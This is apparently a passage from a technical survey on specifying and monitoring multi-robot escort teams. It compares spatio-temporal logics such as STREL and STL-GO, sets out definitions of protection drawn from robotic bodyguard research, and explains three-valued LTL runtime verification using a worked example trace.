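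This example also shows that when links depend on position, a STREL margin does not measure how far the robots can safely drift. At moment 0, robots 3 and 4 are exactly 2 apart, the greatest distance at which a link exists. If the formula allowed only one link, robot 3 would score 1.5 because of robot 4. If the two drifted any further apart, the link would vanish and the score would drop to 0.5, from robot 2. In the separation rule, an error of e metres in each position changes the margin by at most 2e. No such bound holds here, because the margin does not record how close a link is to breaking.

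### Counting neighbours in several graphs

The reach operator can find one suitable neighbour, but some rules require at least two, or at most four. *STL-GO* (spatio-temporal logic with graph operators; Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds operators that count suitable neighbours. It can also use several graphs at once, such as one for sensing, one for communication and one for distance. Edges may have a direction, since a robot can see another that cannot see it.

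The incoming operator, In, has four settings: a set of graphs, a range W of permitted weights, a range E of permitted counts, and a choice between "some graph" and "every graph". In φ counts an agent's incoming edges that have a weight in W and come from agents that satisfy φ. The agent satisfies In φ if this count lies in E for some graph or for every graph in the set, depending on the choice. The outgoing operator, Out, does the same for edges that leave the agent. With the example's 2.5 m radio links, the rule "E1 has at least two incoming radio links" fails in the first three rows, where E1 is linked only to P, and holds in the last two.

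Zhao, Yu and colleagues use "some graph" for redundancy. One of their rules requires that at least one agent can always sense agent i or communicate with it, so the rule tolerates the failure of one kind of link. The operator does not add counts from different graphs, so an escort with one neighbour on camera and a different one on the radio does not satisfy "at least two neighbours in some graph".

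The phrase "every graph" can also mislead. In a drone simulation, Zhao, Yu and colleagues want each drone to be able to both sense another drone and communicate with it within two minutes. Their formula requires at least one neighbour in each of the two graphs, but not the same neighbour in both. This makes no difference in their simulation, because a drone can communicate with every drone it can sense. With different radios, the formula could hold even if no drone could both sense and communicate with the same neighbour.

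The operators count edges, so two edges from the same agent count twice. Zhao, Yu and colleagues use this to study 118 bike-sharing stations in Jersey City, where two stations can be joined by one edge for the travel time on foot and another for the time by public transport. Whenever a busy station had fewer than five bikes, the rule required at least five ways to reach a station with eight or more bikes within eight minutes. The rule held on all 31 days of October 2024. Five ways may lead to only three stations, so a rule about the number of stations would need a different graph.

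STL-GO has two levels. Formulas at the lower level, STL-GO-S, describe one agent and its neighbours. The upper level assigns these formulas to named agents, to every agent in a group or to at least one of them, and also allows ordinary STL predicates over the whole team's state. In one example, team predicates require two followers to stay within 2 m of a leader from 5 to 15 seconds. An STL-GO-S formula requires at least one follower to have a good communication link during that time to an agent within 1 m of an information centre.

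Collision avoidance can also be written as a counting rule that requires each member of a team of three to have exactly two outgoing edges of at least 1 m in the distance graph. The example team passes in all five rows, but the verdict does not show that E1 and E2 came within 0.12 m of breaking the rule, because Zhao, Yu and colleagues define only true-or-false verdicts for STL-GO. The separation rule is therefore better left in its STL form, with counting kept for rules that depend on the number of neighbours.

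### What each logic can express

Two older logics also extend STL with spatial operators. Signal spatio-temporal logic (SSTL) has the operators *somewhere* and *surround*. Spatial aggregation signal temporal logic (SaSTL), made for monitoring smart cities, can count and average over nearby locations. Nenzi and colleagues point out that both assume a fixed graph, which suits sensors on lamp posts but not moving escorts. Zhao, Yu and colleagues compare four logics as follows.

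| Kind of rule | SSTL | SaSTL | STREL | STL-GO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the neighbours with a property | no | yes | no | yes |
| Shortest distance between two agents | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Conditions on every agent along a route | no | no | yes | yes |
| Several graphs in one rule | no | no | no | yes |
| Different rules for different agents in one formula | no | no | no | yes |

The third "yes" for STL-GO is generous, because Zhao, Yu and colleagues reproduce reach or escape by listing every route of a suitable length and joining the conditions for each route with "or". The list depends on the graph at that moment, and for a large team it becomes as long as the list of chains in STL. When distances are in hops, a shorter formula works. "At least one neighbour that satisfies φ₁ and has at least one neighbour that satisfies φ₂" covers a two-hop route, and each further hop adds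 one operator. For routes measured in metres or message time, STREL is more practical.

STL-GO also cannot express averages in general. For example, a rule that at least half of an escort's neighbours must have a charged battery means "at least two" with four neighbours and "at least three" with six, but an STL-GO formula cannot adjust its threshold as the number of neighbours changes. Zhao, Yu and colleagues note that a program with access to the whole trace can count the neighbours first and then set the threshold. That does not help with rules about combined values, such as the mean battery charge of all neighbours, which SaSTL can express.

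### Planning motion from STL-GO rules

In *Multi-Agent Planning with Spatio-Temporal and Topological Constraints using STL-GO*, Paul, Kudalkar and colleagues (2026) compute motion that satisfies a given set of STL-GO rules by translating the rules into constraints for two kinds of solver. A mixed-integer programming (MIP) solver can search for the best plan by some measure, such as path length. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver looks for any plan that meets the constraints.

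For each possible edge, the translation of the In operator introduces a variable that is true only if the edge exists and its weight is in the permitted range. A second variable is true only if the agent at the other end also satisfies φ. The solver adds up these variables, compares the sum with the permitted counts, and combines the results from the different graphs. Paul and colleagues prove that any solution gives a trajectory that satisfies the rule.

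Their main test is a search-and-rescue mission in which "locator" drones find emergencies and assign "rescuer" drones to them. The table gives the total solving time in seconds when the solver does not try to shorten the paths.

| Team | Graph operators | SMT | MIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 locators, 2 rescuers | none | 0.66 | 69 |
| 5 locators, 2 rescuers | sensing, communication and task graphs | 3.56 | 340 |
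| 9 locators, 3 rescuers | none | 1.74 | 277 |
| 9 locators, 3 rescuers | sensing, communication and task graphs | 16.50 | 1,480 |

Adding the three graphs made solving take about five times as long, except for the larger team with SMT, where it took more than nine times as long. The larger team also had to plan for eight combinations of emergencies instead of four, so team size alone does not explain its longer solving times. When Paul and colleagues used the MIP solver to look for the shortest rescuer paths, every configuration hit a time limit, and they report the best plans found by then.

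They also compare STL-GO with HyperLTL, a logic for relations between several traces, on a grid-world task in which a firefighter and a medic must stay within communication range. HyperLTL has only true-or-false propositions, so its version has to list pairs of grid cells. On a 10 × 10 grid, the SMT solver needed 355,100 constraints for HyperLTL and 2,400 for STL-GO. With MIP, STL-GO needed more constraints than HyperLTL (387,500 compared with 356,200) but took less than half the time to solve.

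The proof applies to a model in which one planner controls all the robots, their motion follows known linear equations, and nothing unexpected happens. Edge weights must also be piecewise linear. Straight-line distance is not, so the paper's example of a distance graph uses the sum of the absolute differences in x and y. Two robots kept 1 m apart by that measure can come within 0.71 m of each other in a straight line.

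### The cost of larger teams

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues check a reach formula with an algorithm from Nenzi and colleagues that doesn't need to list all routes. It starts at the possible destinations and works backwards along the links. At each step it adds the link's weight to the distance so far and keeps the smaller of the margin so far and the φ₁ margin of the agent it has just reached. If the distance is within the limits, it records the best margin found for that agent.

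Two partial routes that reach the same agent merge only if their lengths are equal. Lengths in hops are whole numbers, so many routes merge and the computation stays small. Lengths in metres are rarely equal, so the number of partial routes can grow quickly in a dense team. Two robots close together make this worse because routes can go back and forth between them many times before reaching the upper limit. If a rule can use either unit, hops need less computation. Escape needs the shortest distance between every pair of agents. For 500 agents, this is a table of 250,000 entries, which the program must recalculate whenever the graph changes.

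The shape of the network therefore matters as much as the number of robots. In the drone simulation by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, a check whose main computation is evaluating a STREL margin took 0.045 seconds per run for five drones and 0.094 seconds for ten. The time roughly doubled with the size of the team, but every drone communicated only through drone 2, so ten drones had nine links instead of the 45 they would have if every pair were linked.

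Zhao, Yu and colleagues tested STL-GO on the complete distance graph, where every pair of drones has an edge. They checked at 81 starting times whether drones stayed at least 0.3 miles apart for the next two minutes, first for one drone and then for the whole team.

| Drones | Time for one drone (ms) | Time for the team (ms) | Checks the team passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0016 | 0.0055 | 76 of 81 |
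| 10 | 0.0031 | 0.026 | 64 of 81 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 0.61 | 0 of 81 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 2.33 | 0 of 81 |
| 500 | 0.17 | 85.58 | 0 of 81 |

From 100 to 500 drones, the number of pairs grows 25-fold. The time to check one drone grew about sixfold, and the time to check the whole team grew about 37-fold, but each check of a 500-drone team still took less than a tenth of a second. With only 50 drones, the team already failed the rule at every starting time because some pair came too close, though the single drone still passed 59 of its 81 checks.

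## What it means for escorts to shield someone

The example team's second rule requires an escort near the line between H and P whenever H is within 6 m of P. Researchers have defined protection in at least four other ways, and the five definitions give different results for the example run. Most began as training rewards or planning constraints, but an engineer can turn each into a rule for a monitor.

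### Five definitions

Under the simplest definition, escorts shield someone by staying within a set distance of them. Sheikh and Bölöni (2018), in *Designing a Multi-Objective Reward Function for Creating Teams of Robotic Bodyguards*, trained teams of two to four simulated bodyguards. Each bodyguard lost a point for every step it spent closer to the VIP than a minimum distance or farther away than a maximum. They added this penalty because, when the reward depended only on the threat to the VIP, the bodyguards left the VIP and kept the threat low by "attacking" the crowd. That reward calculated a bystander's threat only from the bystander's distance to the VIP, so bodyguards could gain a lot by driving people away but nothing by standing between them and the VIP.

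Blocking the line from the threat to the protected agent is an older idea. *Active Target Defense Differential Game with a Fast Defender* (2015) describes a guidance method that keeps a defending missile on the line of sight between an attacking missile and an aircraft. For robot bodyguards, *Universal Policies to Learn Them All* expresses the same idea as a probability. A bystander who is close to the VIP and has a clear view poses a threat of exp(−A·d/B), where d is the distance and A and B are constants. A bodyguard in the way lowers this to a residual threat RT. The threat from k bystanders together is

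1 − (1 − RT₁)(1 − RT₂)…(1 − RTₖ),

which is the chance that at least one of them succeeds if they act independently. Integrated over the run, it gives the cumulative residual threat.

By this measure, the trained bodyguards did better than quadrant load balancing, a hand-written method from *Controlling The Movement Of Robotic Bodyguards For Maximal Physical Protection*. Their total threat was less than half that of the hand-written method in two scenarios and less than a ninth on a crowded street. But a total over time can hide a brief period of high threat, since one second at 0.5 counts as much as fifty seconds at 0.01. The example team's rule avoids this by applying a threshold at every moment.

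Two papers from the University of New Mexico use a cordon around the protected agent, a circle with a 5 m radius that no obstacle should enter. They are *Defensive Escort Teams via Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Garg, Hasan and colleagues, 2019) and its follow-up, *Defensive Escort Teams for Navigation in Crowds via Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hasan, Garg and colleagues).

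The graph operator *surround* gives a fourth definition, under which P is protected if all its links lead to escorts. The last definition is based on what the threat can see rather than where the escorts are. *BodyGuards* (Tian, Bao and Guo, 2026) gives every adversary a risk region, made up of all the points it can see within a certain range. The protected agent must never enter a risk region.

The table applies all five to the example run. The 5 m cordon and the 3 m range come from the papers, and the other numbers are chosen to suit the example.

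| Rule | What must hold at every moment | Source | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 ≤ d(Eᵢ, P) ≤ 2.5 for every escort Eᵢ | Sheikh and Bölöni | 0.50 m |
| Line | d(H, P) > 6, or an escort is within 0.75 m of the segment from H to P | adapted from *Universal Policies to Learn Them All* | −0.34 m |
| Cordon | d(H, P) ≥ 5 | Garg and colleagues; Hasan and colleagues | 0.00 m |
| Surround | (is P) surround[3] (is an escort) | operator as in Zhao, Zhu and colleagues | holds |
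| Exposure | d(H, P) > 3, or something blocks H's view of P | Tian and colleagues | 2.00 m |

Only the line rule fails. The cordon rule is inconclusive, because H stops exactly 5 m from P.

The exposure rule becomes the line rule if only escorts can block H's view and H's range is 6 m instead of 3 m. So the rules differ in how far H can strike, which the trace does not record.

### Cover on the example run

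The line rule is

always (d(H, P) ≤ 6 implies covered),

where "covered" means that at least one escort is within 0.75 m of the segment between H and P. To find an escort's distance from the segment, take the positions of H and the escort relative to P and call them (h₁, h₂) and (e₁, e₂). If the closest point of the line lies between P and H, the distance is

|h₁e₂ − h₂e₁| / √(h₁² + h₂²).

Otherwise it is the distance to the nearer of P and H. At 2 s, H is at (4, 4) relative to P and E1 is at (2, 0), so E1 is 8/5.66 = 1.41 m from the segment.

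The rule uses the segment between H and P because using the whole line could count an escort standing behind P as a shield. Suppose H had stood on the opposite side of P at 3 s, at (0, −4). E2 would then be behind P and cover nothing, but it would still be only 0.5 m from the infinite line through H and P. Its distance from the segment would be 1.58 m, so the rule would correctly fail.

| Time (s) | H to P (m) | Nearest escort to the segment (m) | Margin of "covered" | Margin of the strict rule | Margin with 1 s to restore cover |
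|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.22 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| 1 | 7.62 | 0.79 | −0.04 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 5.66 | 1.41 | −0.66 | −0.34 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | at least 0.75 |

The strict rule fails at 2 s. Both escorts are 0.66 m too far from the segment, but the margin is only −0.34 because "implies" takes the larger of two numbers, and H is 0.34 m inside the 6 m limit. The smallest change that would satisfy the rule is to move H back, which the escorts can't do. A negative margin here therefore understates how far the escorts are out of position.

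The last column relaxes the rule to

always (d(H, P) ≤ 6 implies eventually[0, 1] covered).

At 2 s, the margin of "eventually" is the larger of −0.66 and 0.25, so the rule now holds at that time. It also holds over the whole run, with a margin of 0.25. The last row needs no further data because P already has cover at 4 s and "eventually" can only raise the margin.

The samples are one second apart, which is as long as the allowance. If every agent moved in a straight line at constant speed between samples, H came within 6 m at 1.78 s and E2 came within 0.75 m of the segment at 2.73 s. In that case, P was without cover for 0.95 s, nearly the whole allowance.

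### When a delay is acceptable

Suppose H can harm P only from within a range r. The team has to restore cover before H gets that close. If H's top speed is v and P's is w, the distance between them can shrink by at most v + w metres per second. For a threat that has just come within 6 m, the longest acceptable delay is therefore

(6 − r) / (v + w).

P walks at 1 m/s. H averages 2.24 m/s between 1 s and 2 s, so it is reasonable to assume a top speed of 3 m/s. The distance between them can then shrink by up to 4 m each second. If the rule begins at 6 m, a one-second delay is acceptable for a threat range r of up to 2 m, which covers someone who has to grab or hit P. If H can throw something 4 m, the delay can be at most half a second. If r is 6 m or more, no delay is acceptable, and the rule needs to begin at a distance greater than 6 m.

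This calculation covers only the moment H arrives. The relaxed formula also permits a one-second gap later, when H may be much closer. If r is 2 m and cover lapses when H is 3 m away, H could be in range a quarter of a second later. The formula even permits an escort to cross the line for an instant once a second and leave P exposed the rest of the time.

*An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) deals with this weakness by requiring two things after a violation. The system must recover within a time α, and it must then keep the rule for at least a time β. For the escorts, this becomes

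always (d(H, P) ≤ 6 implies eventually[0, α] always[0, β] covered).

Because the rule applies at every moment, it also limits later gaps. A stretch of cover lasting β must begin at least β before a gap. Just after that point, the next stretch can begin only when the gap ends, about β + g later for a gap of length g. A later gap is therefore allowed only if g is at most α − β. With α and β both set to one second, the team has one second to begin cover when H arrives, and no gap is allowed after that while H stays within 6 m. The example run satisfies this rule with a margin of 0.25 up to 3 s, but the monitor needs at least one more second of trace to determine the result for the last row.

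### The New Mexico escorts

Garg et al. and Hasan et al. study a payload, such as a vehicle in a convoy, that moves through a dense crowd in a straight line. The payload has a radius of 1.5 m and travels 20 m at up to 0.25 m/s. It shares a 50 m square with up to 90 moving obstacles, each with a top speed of 1 m/s. Like pedestrians, the obstacles steer away from each other and from the escorts, but they do not steer away from the payload. This models a crowd of distracted people. The escorts can therefore protect the payload by making the crowd steer out of its way.

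The stated goal is to minimise P(B ∪ C), the probability that an obstacle enters the cordon (B) or that a collision involves the payload or an escort (C). In training, the escorts earn 1 point when the payload arrives and lose 1 for a collision. Every obstacle inside the cordon costs them

c × (1 − d/5),

where d is its distance from the payload in metres and c is a constant. Hasan and colleagues set c to 0.5. When they made it large, the escorts learned to ram the payload, because a collision ended the run and with it the penalties.

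Each escort senses only what is within 8 m of it, and the escorts exchange no messages. With 90 obstacles, teams of three brought the payload through without a collision in 75% of runs, and teams of two did so in 14%. With more than 20 obstacles, a payload that tried to dodge them alone succeeded in 2% of runs. The trained escorts improved the success rate by up to 83% over escorts in a fixed formation, and by up to 66% over a geometric method that sends each escort to intercept a particular obstacle.

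These success rates don't measure cordon breaches, because a run counts as a success if there are no collisions. A separate measure gives the share of the run during which some obstacle is inside the cordon. A strict rule that obstacles must always stay outside the cordon would be of little use here, because they can start 4.6 m from the payload, inside the 5 m cordon, and some runs would violate the rule before anything moved.

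Keeping the cordon clear and avoiding collisions can also conflict. When Garg and colleagues retrained their escorts without the cordon penalty, the payload's success rate rose by up to 26%, but the escorts protected the cordon at most 12% as well as before. A monitor should therefore report the two separately, since a single verdict on B ∪ C would not show which one the team had given up.

The escorts coped with some conditions they had not trained for. When Hasan and colleagues added random pushes about two and a half times as strong as the usual forces to the crowd's movements, the escorts kept 93% of their normal success rate. But when the payload repeatedly swelled from 1.5 m to 2.5 m within a second, it grew as fast as the escorts could drive and ran into them in 98% of runs. The escorts in the earlier paper, which had a top speed of 3 m/s instead of 1 m/s, kept more than half of their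 normal success rate in the same test.

These papers use the cordon only as a penalty during training and as a statistic afterwards. None of their methods checks it while the escorts work, and Hasan and colleagues state that their method offers no guarantees.

### BodyGuards

In *BodyGuards*, robots lead a human operator through an unmapped building or cave. The adversaries are stationary and their range is known, but their locations are not. The robots protect the operator by scouting ahead rather than by placing themselves in front of anyone, and the walls provide the cover.

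If M(t) is the part of the map that the operator knows at time t and Dₘ is the risk region of adversary m, the operator's position p(t) must satisfy

p(t) ∈ M(t) \ (D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ …),

so the operator stays on known ground and outside every risk region. This is a constraint in a planning problem whose aim is to reach the goal as soon as possible. As with the New Mexico escorts, no monitor checks it during the run.

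Shielding the operator is hard because the operator learns about new rooms and adversaries only when a robot comes back within 5 m and in plain view. An adversary could be standing just beyond the edge of the known map with a clear view of known ground. Tian and colleagues therefore mark potential risk zones, which cover every point such an adversary could see, and keep the operator out of them until a robot has looked. Without these zones, the success rate was 0% in every test.

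In a simulated 50 m by 50 m office with six adversaries, one robot brought the operator to the goal in 532 s after exploring only about 52% of the area. The operator came no closer than 3.2 m to any adversary, and the required minimum was 3 m. The 0.2 m margin is the width of one cell in the robots' map, so it leaves little room for mapping errors. In another test, three robots found that adversaries blocked the best route. The estimated distance to the goal rose from 30 m to 60 m, and the operator turned round in time and arrived after 643 s.

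Tian and colleagues also tried the method with two real robots in a 60 m by 40 m office. One robot found three risk regions across the best route at 450 s, but the operator heard about them only at 472 s. For those 22 seconds the operator's safety depended entirely on the potential risk zones. The operator reached the goal safely after 1,350 s.

### Hard cases

The next table applies the same five rules, with the same numbers, to situations chosen to break them.

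| Situation | Distance | Line | Cordon | Surround | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both escorts on one side of P as at 3 s, threat 4 m away on the other side | holds | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| Threats 4 m away on opposite sides, one escort 1.5 m from P on the line to one of them | holds | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| One escort on the line but 4 m from P, threat 5.5 m away and twice as fast as the escort | fails | holds | holds | holds | holds |
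| P never sets off, and its escorts wait beside it | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |

The surround rule ignores directions and holds in each situation, including the third, where P has no links. A rule about all-round protection has to use positions, for example by limiting the largest angle between neighbouring escorts as seen from P. Two escorts always leave an angle of at least 180° open, so encirclement requires at least three.

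Covering every direction at once takes even more escorts. An escort s metres from P satisfies the line rule for threats up to arcsin(0.75/s) on either side of its own direction. At 2 m that is 44° in total, so full cover would take nine escorts. It would take six at 1.5 m and four at 1 m, though moving escorts this close can conflict with the separation rule. Small teams have to concentrate on the side where the danger is. The three bodyguards in *The Emergence of Complex Bodyguard Behavior Through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* learned to do this, gathering on the sides where bystanders were closer.

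One escort 1.5 m from P can block two threats up to 60° apart, but not two on opposite sides of P. The formula has to require that each threat be blocked. If it required only that some threat be blocked, an escort blocking one threat would satisfy it no matter how many other threats had a clear path to P.

In the third situation the escort is exactly on the line, which gives "covered" its best possible margin of 0.75 m. But the threat moves twice as fast as the escort and can reach P in 2.75 s, while the escort needs 4 s to get back, so the threat has ample time to go round. The exposure rule would fail after 1.25 s, when the threat came within 3 m, but by then the escort could do nothing to stop it.

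Sung, Hiltebrandt-McIntosh and colleagues (2022), in *Protective Mission against a Highly Maneuverable Rogue Drone Using Defense Margin Strategy*, propose a measure for this kind of race. They consider all the points that an attacker can reach no later than the defender, and define the defence margin as the distance from the centre of the protected zone to the nearest of them. For equal top speeds it is

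(‖a‖² − ‖d‖²) / (2‖a − d‖),

where a and d are the positions of attacker and defender relative to the centre. If the result is no larger than the zone's radius, the attacker can get in whatever the defender does. In simulations with noisy sightings of the attacker, a strategy based partly on this measure succeeded at least 36 percentage points more often than simply chasing the attacker.

Which escort position is better depends on the assumed speeds. Suppose the threat is 5.5 m from P and the escort is on the line between them. At equal speeds, the defence margin is 4.75 m if the escort is 4 m from P and only 3.5 m if it is 1.5 m from P, so the forward position looks better. If the threat is twice as fast, the position closer to P is better. The threat can reach P before the forward escort does, but it cannot get within 2.5 m of P before the closer escort can intercept it.

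An escort closer to P also needs less speed to stay on the line. If the threat circles P at a distance L, an escort at distance s from P needs to move only s/L times as fast. At 4 seconds in the example, E2 needs 30% of H's sideways speed. Garcia (2015) notes in *Escape Regions of the Active Target Defense Differential Game* that a defender pursuing the attacker under line-of-sight guidance must be at least as fast as the attacker.

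At 2 s, when the line rule fails, either escort alone would have a defence margin of 3.13 m if P stood still and H were no faster than the escorts. That is hardly less than E2's 3.25 m at 4 s, when E2 stands exactly on the line. So if H has to reach P in person, P was about as safe at 2 s as at 4 s. If H can throw something or only wants a photograph, P was exposed at 2 s, because no escort could get in the way in time. The defence margin is therefore the better test for threats that have to come close, and the line rule for attacks that travel straight and fast.

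The fourth situation satisfies all five rules because none of them requires P to go anywhere. A rule can also hold merely because no threat came near. Adding a goal with a deadline, such as "eventually[0, 60] P is at the exit", would require P to make the journey. Tian and colleagues build the goal into the problem itself. In the New Mexico work, the payload moves at a constant speed whatever the escorts do. If the escorts could slow it down, they would have a reason to do so, because the reward includes 0.01 points per step as well as 1 point for arriving. An 80-second journey has about 400 steps, which earn about 4 points before discounting.

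### Whether an escort may be lost

An escort on the line between H and P is closer to H than P is, so if H is close enough to harm P, it is also close enough to harm that escort. Once P is in range, a rule that P must have cover therefore conflicts with a rule that no escort may be in range, and someone has to decide whether an escort is expendable. In the example run, H never came closer than 3.35 m to an escort, so with a range of 3 m the rules did not conflict.

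Hasan and colleagues count a hit on an escort as a failure, just like a hit on the payload. *Collaborative Threat-Aware Autonomy (CTAA)* (Sharma, Sinha and Weintraub, 2026) instead gives the primary vehicle a weight of 2, its escort 1 and a decoy 0.5. The three cross a corridor guarded by two hostile pursuers, on parallel routes 0.9 m apart. The team's exposure is the weighted sum of the vehicles' risks over time, so a second of danger for the primary counts as much as two for the escort or four for the decoy.

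In one simulated crossing, a pursuer captured the escort while the primary and the decoy got through. The primary's highest risk was 0.52, compared with 0.68 for a vehicle that crossed alone. Sharma and colleagues call the capture "a mission-enabling sacrifice". In another simulation, each pursuer chased the nearest vehicle. The pursuers captured the escort after 1.70 s and the decoy after 2.45 s, and the primary arrived unharmed at about 11.2 s.

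The weights affect the exposure score but not the steering, which works the same way for all three vehicles. They also don't affect the definition of success, which requires only that at least one vehicle arrives. A run would therefore count as a success if the pursuers caught the primary but the decoy reached its goal. This is the wrong test when the primary carries a person, though it may make sense for three drones on the same errand.

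The main result also depends on this definition. If each of N vehicles gets through independently with probability p, at least one gets through with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.72 and three vehicles, that is 0.978. The gain over a single vehicle is 25.8 percentage points, or 35.8% in relative terms, though the paper describes it as 35.8 percentage points. In 100 trials with varied threats, a single vehicle got through 66% of the time, and at least one of the three got through every time.

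In the run with the chasing pursuers, the outcome also depended on their staying where they were afterward. The primary still had almost nine seconds to go, and the pursuers moved twice as fast. If they had resumed the chase, the sacrifice might have gained very little.

An escort can draw a threat away without being caught. *Minimum-Time Trajectory for Escort-Assisted Evasion from a Sensing-Limited Pursuer* (Faysal, Von Moll and colleagues, 2026) describes a pursuer that waits until an agent enters its sensing circle of radius r and then chases that agent. The escort enters on purpose and flees, which opens a route for the leader, who must always stay further than r from the pursuer. If the pursuer and escort move at the same speed, the pursuer never catches the escort. If the pursuer's speed v is greater than the escort's speed u, it catches the escort at a distance of rv/(v − u) from where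 the pursuer started. With r = 6 m, v = 2.5 m/s and u = 2 m/s, this happens after 12 seconds, at a distance of 30 m. Decoys need the exposure rule because the escort would break the distance rule, and probably the line rule, for all that time while doing its job.

When robots guard a person, losing an escort seems acceptable, provided that the rule for success applies only to the person and the remaining escorts can close the gap. In the work of Garg and colleagues, the escorts needed about 3 s to rearrange after losing one. At the speeds assumed for the example, H and P could come 12 m closer in that time, so the team would have to begin covering P when H was still 12 m out of range of P, or keep a spare escort in place. If the escorts are crewed vehicles, as in a military convoy, the rule should also include their safety.

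### What must be true of the threats

All these systems depend on assumptions about the threats, and the assumptions differ widely.

| Work | Threats | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | up to 90, no faster than the escorts | walk about without hostile intent and give way to escorts |
| Tian and colleagues | several, at unknown places, with a known range | never move |
| Sung and colleagues | one, no faster than the defender | moves unpredictably, and the defender sees it less exactly from further away |
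| Faysal and colleagues | one, as fast as the escort | waits, then chases the first agent it senses, without knowing the leader's goal |
| Sharma and colleagues | two, each able to take one target at a time | patrol, or chase the nearest vehicle |

Some of these assumptions could easily fail. Hasan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that escorts cannot succeed when aggressive obstacles greatly outnumber them. Escorts also lose their main means of protection against an attacker that does not try to avoid them. A pursuer that recognised the primary vehicle could ignore the decoys.

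For the example, the version of the line rule that gives the escorts one second when H arrives and allows no later gap does imply that P is safe, if all of the following are true:

- H is the only threat, and the monitor knows where it is.
- H can harm P only from within 2 m, and H starts the run at least 6 m from P.
- H never moves faster than 3 m/s, and P never faster than 1 m/s.
- An attack travels in a straight line, and an escort within 0.75 m of that line stops it.

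The last condition is demanding. An escort with a radius of 0.5 m, like those in the New Mexico simulations, would not block the line from 0.75 m away unless it could move into the path in time. For bullets or cameras, the rule should replace 0.75 m with half the width of the escort's body, or less if P is too wide to treat as a point.

A monitor can check the speeds while the robots run and raise an alarm if another agent appears and heads for P. It cannot measure H's range or determine what H intends, so whoever writes the rule has to supply both. If H's range turns out to be 5.5 m instead of 2 m, the example run still satisfies the rule even though H had a clear shot at P shortly after 2 s.

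## How a monitor reaches a verdict during a run

So far, the results for the example team have come from the finished table, but an online monitor receives one row at a time. At 2 s, H is 5.66 m from P and neither escort is close enough to the line between them. If the escorts have one second to restore cover, nobody can tell at 2 s whether they will keep the rule, because that depends on a row that does not exist yet.

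### Three verdicts for an unfinished trace

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define a three-valued version of LTL for this situation. Given a formula φ and the finite trace observed so far, the verdict is

- satisfied if every infinite continuation of the trace satisfies φ,
- violated if no infinite continuation satisfies φ,
- undecided otherwise.

"Every continuation" includes movements that no robot could carry out. Two escorts that are 1.01 m apart and closing at 4 m/s will break the separation rule however hard they brake, but the verdict stays undecided until they do. To reach a verdict earlier, the monitor needs a model or a forecast of the motion.

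A monitor cannot work out the verdict on a formula from the verdicts on its parts. Before the first row arrives, "E1 eventually leads" and "E1 eventually does not lead" are both undecided, but joining them with "or" gives a rule that any first row satisfies, so its verdict is already "satisfied". "E1 eventually leads, or E2 eventually leads" also has two undecided halves, but is itself undecided. Bauer and colleagues concluded that nobody could define the three-valued logic part by part. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) does so by giving each part of a formula the set of traces that settle it instead of a single verdict. A working monitor likewise has to store more than verdicts, and can do this in two main ways.

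### Translating the rule into an automaton

Bauer and colleagues turn a formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them as it reads events. For example, the formula could express the rule "the escorts keep formation until P reaches the exit".

1. A program translates the rule and its negation into two Büchi automata, which read infinite traces. A Büchi automaton accepts a trace if it can pass through certain marked states infinitely often while reading it.
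2. For each state of both automata, the program checks whether any infinite trace could still be accepted from there. It discards the states where the answer is no.
3. The program feeds the observed events to both automata and keeps track of all the states each could be in. If the automaton for the rule has no state left, no continuation can satisfy the rule, and the verdict is "violated". If the automaton for the negation has none left, no continuation can break the rule, and the verdict is "satisfied". Otherwise the verdict is "undecided".
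4. To save work during the run, the program can combine the two automata into one beforehand and merge states that behave alike.

The monitor for the formation rule has three states. It stays in "undecided" while the escorts keep formation and P is still on the way. It moves to "satisfied" when P reaches the exit, or to "violated" if the formation breaks first, and it never leaves either of these states.

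Each new event then requires one table lookup. The table can be enormous, because step 1 can increase the size exponentially and combining the automata in step 4 can do so again. This growth is rarely a problem in practice. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 54 rules from a survey of real specifications, and the number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula. Their generator is available as *LTL3 Tools*.

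### Rewriting the rule after each row

The other construction keeps the formula itself and updates it. It relies on laws that split a formula into a part about the present and a part about the next row:

always φ = φ and next (always φ)

φ until ψ = ψ or (φ and next (φ until ψ))

After each row, the monitor replaces every proposition about the present with true or false, removes one "next" from the rest and simplifies. The result is the rule that the remaining rows must satisfy, which Herd and colleagues call an obligation.

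With one row per second, three rules for the example team are:

- S: always separated
- C: always (near implies covered)
- D: always (near implies (covered or next covered))

"Near" means that H is within 6 m of P. D is the cover rule with a one-second delay. The last three columns of the table show what remains of each rule after each row.

| Time (s) | Near | Covered | S | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
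| 0 | no | yes | S | C | D |
| 1 | no | no | S | C | D |
| 2 | yes | no | S | false | covered and D |
| 3 | yes | yes | S | false | D |
| 4 | yes | yes | S | false | D |

S never changes, so its verdict is "undecided" in every row. If the run has no set end, this verdict can only change to "violated". C becomes "false" at 2 s and stays false, although an escort covers P again one second later. At 2 s, D gains the obligation "covered", which the next row must meet. The row for 3 s meets it, and the obligation disappears. If P had still lacked cover, D would have become "false" at 3 s.

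The three-valued verdict on D is "undecided" in all five rows, so it does not show that anything was pending at 2 s. Amjad and colleagues describe a four-valued variant, RV-LTL, which replaces "undecided" with a provisional verdict based on whether the property would hold if the trace ended now. D would be provisionally violated at 2 s and provisionally satisfied in the other rows. This verdict is useful on an operator's screen, but it may change with the next row.

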